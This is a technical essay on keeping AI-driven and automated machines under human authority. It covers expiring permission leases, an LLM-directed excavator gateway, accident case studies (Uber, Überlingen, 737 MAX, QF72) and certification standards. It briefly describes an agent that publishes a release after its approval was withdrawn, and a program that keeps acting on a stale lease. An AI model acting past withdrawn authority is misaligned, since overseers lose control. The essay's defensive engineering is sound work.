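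Suppose a two-wheeled robot balances with a 1 kHz loop, and a supervisor that runs ten times a second grants it a speed limit valid for 300 ms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Every 100 ms, the supervisor checks that the robot's task still has approval. It then sends a new grant with a top speed of 1 m/s, a serial number, an expiry time and a message authentication code.
2. A low-priority task on the robot checks the code and the serial number. It then replaces the stored limits in a single step, so the loop never reads a mixture of old and new ones.
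3. In every 1 ms cycle, the loop compares the requested speed with the limit and the clock with the expiry time.
4. If one renewal goes missing, nothing changes, because the stored grant is still valid.
5. If the grant expires, the loop lowers the speed limit to 0.2 m/s and keeps balancing throughout.

The loop never waits for a message, and one grant covers 300 cycles. Checking the grant at low priority is acceptable here because a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters when grants arrive every 100 ms.

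The disadvantage is that the robot may keep moving after somebody withdraws permission. If the supervisor has just sent a grant and can only stop renewing it, the robot may travel at 1 m/s for another 300 ms, or 0.3 m. Slowing to 0.2 m/s at a rate of 2 m/s² takes another 0.24 m. Whoever approves the limits has to accept the total of 0.54 m. An explicit order to slow down would usually act sooner, but it could get lost, whereas expiry needs no message.

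A shorter validity period would reduce this distance but make the robot slow down unnecessarily more often. With a period of 300 ms, the robot can miss one renewal and receive the next up to 100 ms late without triggering the fallback. With 150 ms, one missed renewal would trigger it. *Physical AI* gives the general rule that a lease must allow for renewal delays and still leave time for a tested fallback.

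If a grant's 300 ms validity period started on arrival, a grant that had spent two seconds in a queue would look new. To prevent this, the robot can include its own clock reading in each status message. The supervisor returns that reading with the grant, and the 300 ms count from that time. Because only the robot's clock is used, the two machines don't need synchronised clocks.

Designers also need to choose carefully what to narrow on expiry. An unstable plant with a = 5 can recover only from deviations smaller than a fifth of its largest command. If expiry cut that command from 10 to 4 units, the largest recoverable deviation would fall from 2 to 0.8, and a plant at 1 would run away. In the balancing robot, expiry should therefore limit the travel speed and leave the balancing torque alone. *Physical AI* gives the similar example of a gripper that may need to keep holding its load. Since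 holding heats the motor and uses energy, the designer must also provide a way to put the load down.

A lease doesn't physically stop anything. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, calls it "coordination metadata, not a physical emergency stop". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another weakness, which applies equally to machines. A program may freeze, resume after its lease has expired and carry on as though the lease were still valid. A command it sent before expiry can also arrive afterwards. The remedy is to number each transfer of authority and have the receiving device reject commands with an old number.

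### Stopping an excavator with a full bucket

An excavator is a harder case than the balancing robot because it may be swinging tonnes of soil when permission ends. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator that takes its jobs from a language model. Trusted software turns each proposed job into an exact motion, and a gateway issues a lease that permits this motion once. Just before the machine starts, the gateway checks that the approval still holds and that no joint has drifted by more than about 0.1 radians (6 degrees). During the motion, a supervisor checks the approval every 10 ms, as often as the simulated controller runs.

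The experimenters closed the dump site at ten moments in each of four digging jobs and compared three responses. The torque and settling times come from the closures that occurred while the machine was swinging towards the site.

| Response to the closure | Most soil dumped in the closed site | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit | Longest time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the approved motion | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
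| Freeze the target position | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s |
| Follow a computed stop | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s |

Freezing the target is the simplest way to pause a machine, but it strained the swing drive. The computed stop slows the joints smoothly and curls the bucket to keep the soil in. It was much gentler but spilled slightly more soil. With either response, no soil landed in the closed site if the closure came before dumping began.

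The simulation paused its clock while the software computed the stop, so the results don't show how far a real excavator would swing during that computation. Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove that the supervisor detects a withdrawal within 10 ms of its being recorded, but the stop takes effect only after the software has also computed and installed it. For a real machine, engineers would have to bound that additional time.

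### When the answer doesn't arrive

Zero trust is an approach to network security in which a device gets no privileges from its place on the network and every request must be authorised using current information. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) adapts this approach to machines and infrastructure. For time-critical actions, it requires either a local decision or a contingency authorised in advance. Stored authority must have a stated scope, duration and conditions for withdrawal. If the preferred response can't take effect in time, the system must use a declared fallback. Designers may not assume that the most restrictive response is the safest.

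This closely matches the expiring envelope. It also distinguishes between three abilities a suspicious device may have: issuing commands, influencing automatic decisions through its measurements, and reporting to an operator. The system can withdraw the first two and keep the third, so that operators can still see the process they need to control.

Lotto and colleagues tested their design on a simulated power grid with 30 nodes and six controllable generators. When they raised the authorisation delay from 0.1–0.2 s to 0.4–0.6 s and sent the same commands, the average peak frequency deviation grew from 0.028 to 0.042 Hz, and the average settling time tripled to 0.23 s. With both delays, the deviation stayed within the model's hard limit of 1.5 Hz.

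Restricting the remote commands sent to suspicious generators also caused problems. It led to between 15 and 23 violations of the model's physical limits per 8,000 decisions at each of three load levels, while leaving all the generators under full remote control led to none. At the highest load, the violations were power surpluses in which at least one generator was holding its last approved output.

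The method for choosing a better response has weaker support. Predicting the static consequences of each restriction changed none of the decisions. Adding a prediction of how the grid would behave over the next few seconds changed 92 of 8,000 decisions. Those changes reduced the stress on the grid in 40 cases and increased it in 49.

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) handles timeouts differently. In its design, one component proposes an action, a separate model scores its safety, and an enforcement layer decides whether to allow it. If the score takes too long, the layer blocks high-risk actions, including irreversible ones and "high-impact actuation". It may let lower-risk actions proceed and log them for review. Repeated timeouts put the whole system into a degraded mode.

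Blocking is safe when the machine can stay as it is without the command. This covers starting a press, unlocking a gate, accepting a new destination and installing software. It also covers a request for wider limits during a movement, because the old limits stay in force until they expire. Blocking is unsafe when the command keeps a process under control, as when a brake controller releases a wheel that is about to lock. Starting a press and releasing a brake are both high-impact actuation, so the designer has to base the timeout behavior on what the plant will do if the command never comes, not on the impact of the action.

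Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated their design twice, neither time on a moving machine. One demonstration repaired a learned scoring model offline. The other sorted 15 draft replies to patients into those to send, block or escalate for review.

### Checks at the moment of execution

Some researchers would object to any approval given in advance, because circumstances may change before the action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release, then publishes it after someone has withdrawn the only approval. The agent completes its task without authority. The paper proposes that a complete and current justification must cover the exact effect at the instant the system commits to it.

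A particular permission can become invalid even if the agent's general authority stays the same. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), someone withdraws a single required approval. The system then moves to a new version number, and the component that enforces permissions must reject any permission tied to the old number.

The excavator study's software tests, which included 552 attacks, support this position. One version of the gateway checked everything at approval, but before the motion began it checked only that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused. This version let 120 unauthorised motions through, for instance after someone had withdrawn approval or swapped the target. The version that repeated the full check let none through. An unexpired permission is therefore not enough by itself. The second check also needs some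 tolerance. A version that required an exact match with the approved starting state rejected 24 of 120 legitimate requests because the machine had moved by 4 mm.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that requiring approval for every action makes systems unusably slow or drives teams to bypass the controls. It proposes letting routine actions proceed within revocable limits and making only irreversible ones wait for approval. *Faramesh* (2026) argues for authorisation at execution but accepts that human review can't keep up with every action.

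Watson's *Action Architecture Still Stops Short of the Physics* combines the two concerns. He wants a small, unchangeable yes-or-no check at the last point before an action takes effect, with conditions that people set beforehand. He gives no source for his claim that an agent can cause irreversible change in about ten microseconds. Neither his article nor O'Reilly's reports a test.

A stored-limit check largely satisfies both positions. It examines every command when it is executed, and nothing has to wait. But in the balancing robot, the information it relies on may be up to 300 ms old. A remote check has a milder form of the same problem, since someone could withdraw approval while the answer is on its way back. With an expiring grant, the designer at least knows the information's maximum age. The loop can also read a local "permission withdrawn" flag in every cycle, so a withdrawal takes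 effect within about a millisecond of reaching the robot.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* itself accepts a stored approval when one service holds the approval and another carries out the action. The first service issues an expiring reservation for one exact effect. A 1 kHz loop would need a thousand reservations every second, so in practice each reservation has to cover a range of commands for a period, including commands that nobody has examined individually.

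An excavator's joints can stay within their stored limits whether the site below is open or closed. Stored limits can enforce the closure only if someone has translated it into numbers, such as an area where the bucket must not open. Otherwise, a slower check has to compare the whole task with its current approval before the action becomes irreversible.

A machine rarely reaches that point with a single command. One 62.5 µs voltage command hardly moves a motor, and the simulated excavator swung for several seconds before it dumped its load. A half-second check could still have prevented the dumping if the machine had a safe way to stop. A sound design therefore checks numerical limits in every cycle, checks the purpose of the task whenever its authority changes, and runs a final check before any irreversible action.

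### Mission software and flight software

Designers can support this division by giving each component only one kind of authority. In *CRAFT* (2026), a design for robot agents, planners and learned components can only propose actions. A supervisor starts operations, sets their deadlines and cancels them. The robot's controller issues the motor commands, and its rate and stopping behaviour don't depend on the planner or the network. The supervisor doesn't treat the controller's acknowledgement of a cancellation as proof that the robot has stopped. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar separation, in which every layer has a stated update rate, limit of authority, monitor and fallback, and every command has a maximum lifetime.

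The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme applies the same idea to uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril built the first two types of aircraft, while RTX and Shield AI supply the mission autonomy software. This software decides where to go and what to do there, while separate flight software keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces. The two communicate through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, an Air Force-controlled interface standard that is meant to let the service change the mission software without rebuilding the flight-critical software. Public accounts describe this division more fully than what happens if the mission software stops responding.

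In the "offboard" mode of PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, a separate computer sends targets for position, speed or attitude, and the autopilot's own fast loops carry them out. The computer must send at least two messages a second. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, one second by default, PX4 keeps the drone stable, leaves offboard mode and carries out a preset response, such as holding position, returning or landing.

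The timing resembles that of an expiring grant, but the messages show only that the other computer is still running. A planner could keep sending them indefinitely after its mission lost approval. To check authority as well, the drone would need a separate grant from whoever approves the mission, and would have to reject the planner's targets once that grant expired.

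## Service records and accident reports

Most prototypes that keep governance out of the fast control loops have run only in simulation. Designers of vehicles in service have faced the same choices for decades, such as how long a system should wait before acting and which instruction it should follow when two conflict. After a serious accident, official investigators can often reconstruct the effects of those choices to within a fraction of a second.

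### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence from the car's data.

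| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | The laser scanner detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2–2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
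| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | The software again sees an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software starts a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | The operator starts to steer, which switches the self-driving system off |

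The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. It identified the emergency 4.4 seconds after the radar first detected her.

Uber called the next second "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms would otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how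 many of these followed unnecessary braking, but braking hard when nothing is ahead makes such crashes more likely.

The delay worked like an approval step before braking, and it depended on an operator who received no alert when it began. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, a driver had to brake fully by about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so even an attentive operator could not have prevented the crash by reacting when the delay began.

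Removing the delay alone would have changed little. At 19.3 m/s, the car needed about 27 m to stop within its braking limit, but it was about 22 m from the woman. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, so without the delay it would have sounded the alarm and begun slowing gradually one second earlier. If it had instead braked at once as hard as its limits allowed, the car would still have reached her at roughly 15 m/s, because its deceleration could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 10 m/s.

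The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brake module had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. In a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 4.5 m/s.

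The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to the combination of the delay, a design that did not brake merely to reduce harm, and the lack of an adequate backup. Afterwards, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also let Volvo's system run alongside its own, with a rule for which one takes priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 11 m/s on a one-mile loop. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop, so fewer situations call for emergency braking.

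### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that above 20,000 ft, TCAS warns the crew of traffic 48 seconds before that point and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, at 35 seconds. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots have five seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute, and TCAS's designers expected them to act without asking an air traffic controller.

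On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 ft near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole area from two workstations about three metres apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, so a German controller who noticed the danger could not reach him.

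1. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic.
2. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend.
3. With 36 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down.
4. With 29 seconds left, the controller repeated his instruction to descend.
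5. With 13 seconds left, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller was busy with another aircraft.
6. The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different source of instructions. Either source could have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction came too late to ensure the required separation, but the Tupolev had descended 1,100 ft by the time of the collision and would probably have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 ft.

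The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) attributed the collision to the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, and rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly required pilots to follow TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. A year and a half before the collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had missed each other by 35 ft after a similar conflict, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012).

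In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, as MiGFlug reports. The main reason is that checking an advisory with the controller might use up the seconds needed for the manoeuvre, as the BFU's report warned. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports one exception from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation: pilots must still avoid hitting the ground.

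The rule is set before the flight, so crews don't have to decide in the last half-minute whether to follow TCAS or the controller. TCAS takes precedence only for a short vertical manoeuvre, and the controller directs the aircraft the rest of the time. The same approach could work for a robot whose planner and safety monitor conflict, provided the designers decide in advance which has priority and when. However, a fixed priority depends on the quality of the information behind it, and it is riskier when the system with priority can move the controls itself.

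### A function that could act again and again

The Boeing 737 MAX had a Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

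On 28 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX was wrong by 21 degrees. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) recounts that MCAS began pushing the nose down after the pilots retracted the flaps. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the function. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, seems to have been crucial in helping the crew. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser (Bellamy, 2019). The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew and the same fault, and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later.

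MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it acted. If the pilots used their trim switches to move it back, MCAS could act again five seconds later, so limiting each movement did not limit the total. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilots correct only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees from where it started after five cycles, and the next activation takes it to 5 degrees. On the accident flight, the captain corrected the movements more than 20 times. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose-down movements built up.

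The design relied on the pilots to correct a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The false reading also set off other warnings, including continuous shaking of the captain's control column. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the alerts, repeated activations and radio calls together were more than the crew could manage. Pilots may respond within three seconds to one clear fault in a simulator but take longer when several alarms point to different problems.

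In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, as had happened in the Lion Air crash of October 2018. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing then changed the software to compare both sensors and to stay inactive if they disagree too much. It also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and reduced its total authority so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

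A clamp on each command may not be enough for a learned controller, because a robot limited to 1 cm per command can still move a metre in 100 commands. The limit must also cover the accumulated effect, and resetting a fault or handing over to another operator must not clear the running total while the displacement remains.

### Three sensors and one bad rule

Redundant sensors help only if the software combines them well. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, while the other two worked correctly throughout. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angles of attack by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

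The computers compared the values from all three units but used the average of only two to fly the aircraft. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1, one of those two, sends a spike of 50 degrees.

1. The computers detect that unit 1 disagrees with the others. They hold the last valid average, 2 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ends almost at once, so the computers don't reject the unit permanently.
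3. After 1.2 seconds, the computers return to live data. If another spike arrives at exactly that moment, they accept it, and the average becomes 26 degrees.
4. The computers treat this as an approaching stall and push the nose down.

Taking the median of all three values in every cycle would have always given 2 degrees. The designers had protected the aircraft against a single spike, and FlightGlobal reports that investigators considered the algorithm very effective in general. It failed only when the spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Having several flight control computers did not help because they all applied the same rule to the same data, which made the rule a common cause of failure.

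The pilot could not immediately overrule the computers. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) recounts that he pulled his control stick all the way back and the computers blocked the input. The protection against stalling normally has priority over the pilot because a frightened pilot might pull the nose up into a stall. On this flight, the protection was acting on false data but still had priority.

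Investigators traced the spikes to an intermittent fault in which the unit's processor mislabelled data, but they never found out what triggered it. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit can't affect it. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011), the original algorithm's flaw is known to have led to a pitch-down command only once in more than 28 million flight hours. One event is too few to estimate a rate well, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion.

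### Six thousand aircraft with one suspect computer

Another Airbus pitched down unexpectedly on 30 October 2025. JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 ft in smooth air. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, states that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 ft, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

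The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help to control its pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue told the FAA its engineers had identified the second ELAC as the cause of the upset. According to the BEA's notice, the upset probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. If so, the handover, which was meant to keep the aircraft flying after a fault, may have taken too long or passed on a bad command. This is a hypothesis, since the notice contains only preliminary data.

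On 28 November, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Airbus estimated that the problem might affect about 6,000 jets, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). High-energy particles can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. Designers normally expect such errors and add ways to detect or correct them, so radiation alone would not explain why a wrong value could move the elevator.

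The official documents point to the computer and its software. The NTSB's account, which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, calls the design of the ELAC software a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, but does not mention radiation. Both explanations could be true, because a particle could have corrupted a value that the software then failed to reject. The NTSB's account describes the investigation as ongoing, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

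The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives on the day of Airbus's warning, without waiting for a final answer. EASA's directive required airlines to remove the affected version, ELAC B L104, before an aircraft's next flight and to install version L103+. Airlines could make up to three short flights without passengers to reach a place where they could do the work. The measure was mainly a return to an earlier version. One engineer in the online discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall* (2025) was most surprised that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

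FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft soon still needed modification. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive. It keeps the ban on the affected version but lets airlines install other approved versions, including later ones. It describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. EASA warns that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

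Redundancy within each aircraft can't protect a fleet from a shared design fault. A company that updates a learned controller on thousands of robots at once faces the same risk. It needs to know which version each robot runs and have an earlier version it can still trust. Some of the affected elevator aileron computers (ELACs) could accept new software directly and others could not, so how quickly a fleet can return to an earlier version depends partly on its hardware.

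### An automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are distracted or disoriented, or because they faint when hard turns drain blood from the brain. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and takes over, without the pilot's approval, when further delay would bring the path too close to the ground.

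This rule resembles that of the Simplex monitor, which switches to the fallback at the last moment when the fallback can still succeed. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s with its wings already level. It would lose about 210 m of height during a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Because the aircraft descends 125 m every second, a one-second approval step would raise the trigger height from 210 to 335 m. The system would then interrupt many steep dives that the pilot had under control.

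Unwanted ("nuisance") activations were a central concern for the designers because pilots tend to switch off systems they don't trust. The designers put avoiding harm first, not interfering with the mission second and preventing collisions third. Acting late reduces interference with the mission but leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path. The system doesn't need the pilot's approval, so it can act when the pilot is unconscious. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

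The US Air Force Research Laboratory reports in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from the laboratory's earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one case in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright.

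These are strong results for a fully automatic intervention, but the official count covers only saves. It omits unwanted activations and flight hours, so nobody can calculate from it how often the system interrupts safe flying. AFRL also states that three-quarters of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these accidents. The 98 percent figure is an estimate, and 12 rescued pilots are too few to confirm it.

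### Accidents that nobody counts

Accident reports cover cases where something went badly wrong. If Uber's one-second delay prevented a pointless emergency stop, no investigator had a reason to study the event. The NTSB's report therefore can't show whether the delay prevented more harm than it caused. The same problem affects TCAS. Investigators can establish that two crews followed different orders at Überlingen, but they can't count how often a brief exchange with a controller had resolved a conflict safely.

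A good service record can also mislead. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a fatal crash, the true rate could still have been as high as one in about 17,000 trips under the 3/n rule. The trips also differed in how much they tested, because operators only occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a drive along an empty road doesn't show how the car responds to them.

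Auto GCAS is unusual because its successes leave an intact aircraft and a recording of the manoeuvre as evidence. Even so, someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without help. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot was already starting to pull up. Developers of learned controllers could collect better evidence by recording every intervention, needed or not, along with operating hours and conditions.

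Few of these cases involved machine learning. TCAS, MCAS, Auto GCAS and the Airbus flight controls all use conventional software. Uber's car relied on machine learning, but engineers chose the design rules that delayed braking, limited it and discarded earlier positions. These records are therefore good evidence of how waiting, priorities and limits can fail, but much weaker evidence of how often a neural network inside a flight control or brake loop would issue a dangerous command, because such networks have hardly any service history.

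## Rules and standards: what must be shown before the loop runs

Regulators judge a control system's design, the evidence for its safety and any later changes, but they don't check the individual commands it sends to an airliner's elevators, a car's brakes or a factory motor. In some industries, they leave much of this work to the manufacturer. If a computer commands an elevator every 10 ms, one approval covers the about 20 billion commands it issues in 60,000 hours of flight.

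### From a hazard to an assurance level

The elevators are the surfaces on an aircraft's tail that pitch the nose up or down. Before designing the function that moves them, the manufacturer lists the ways it could fail and judges the worst effect of each. A wrong command near the ground could kill everyone on board, so this failure is catastrophic and the billion-hour target applies.

Nobody can measure such a low failure rate for software, so regulators demand more careful development as the potential harm increases. DO-178C, the software standard that both the FAA and EASA accept, sets how many objectives developers must meet at each level of potential harm.

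| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | No coverage requirement |

One objective is to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line doesn't belong in the program. At level A, someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the 71 objectives.

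The coverage criterion at level A is called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the software pushes the nose down if the aircraft is airborne and either its angle of attack is too large or its speed is too low. Four tests are enough to meet the criterion for this decision.

| Test | Airborne | Angle too large | Speed too low | Pushes nose down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
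| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is airborne, so they show that this condition matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the angle, and tests 3 and 4 for the speed. Test 1 alone would be enough at level C, and tests 1 and 2 would be enough at level B. A program that omitted the speed condition would pass tests 1 and 2 but fail test 4.

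The same rules apply to anything else that can stop the command. If a policy engine could block an elevator command, its failure might be as serious as the elevator computer's, and it would need level A too. Its developers would have to trace all its code to requirements and test every condition this way. DO-178C also covers data files that change what a program does, so each new written rule would need verification before use. A company that edits its rules every week could not work like this, which is a reason to keep a general policy engine out of the elevator's loop even if it were fast enough.

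After approval, the manufacturer keeps the software under configuration control. Each version has its own part number, and engineers can rebuild it exactly from stored files. Before changing even one line, they analyse what else the change could affect. After making it, they repeat the relevant tests. The regulator decides how closely to examine the change based on how significant it is.

Monitoring continues after an aircraft enters service. In the United States, a manufacturer must report certain kinds of failure to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. If a fault makes a whole fleet unsafe, the regulator can order a change, as EASA did when it required airlines to replace the A320's elevator software.

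### Brakes and motor drives

Car makers use ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They rate each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, from 1 to 4 for how often drivers are in a situation where it matters, and from 1 to 3 for how hard it is to control. A sudden loss of all braking gets the highest rating on each scale, for a sum of 10, which gives the strictest integrity level, D. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. As in aviation, software has no numerical target and must meet development and testing requirements instead.

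ISO 26262 is an industry standard, and the legal requirements are separate. Many countries, including those of the European Union, apply UN Regulation 13-H to passenger car brakes. It requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m and its anti-lock system to use at least 75 percent of the available grip. For complex electronic controls, the manufacturer must also explain the safety concept to a test organisation, which checks how the system behaves when parts fail. The United States does not require approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the regulator can later investigate and demand a recall.

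For motor drives, IEC 61800-5-2 defines a set of safety functions. The simplest is safe torque off, which keeps the drive from supplying any power that could turn the motor. Drives commonly do this by blocking the switching signals to the power transistors through two separate channels. The function doesn't brake the motor, so a motor that coasts evenly from 3,000 revolutions a minute to a stop in two seconds turns another 50 times. Other functions build on this one. Safe stop 1 slows the motor and then removes the torque, and safely-limited speed triggers a stop if the motor turns too fast.

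The current loop under these functions often doesn't need its own safety rating, because safe torque off works whatever voltage the loop has calculated. A manufacturer could in principle replace the loop's PI controller with a neural network without changing the safety function. This works only for machines that are safe without torque, which excludes an aircraft's elevator in flight.

### A standard for monitors and fallbacks

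ASTM F3269 applies runtime assurance to aircraft, which can't just stop in flight. The standards body ASTM published it for drones in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. Engineers can't assure a "complex function", such as a learned controller, by conventional means, so the standard describes how to surround it with parts they can assure. As in the Simplex architecture, these include a monitor, one or more fallbacks and a switch. The standard adds an input manager, which checks the data the monitor and fallbacks rely on.

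The developer has to show that a fallback can take over in time and that a fault in the complex function can't disable the other parts. A regulator still has to accept the method for a particular aircraft.

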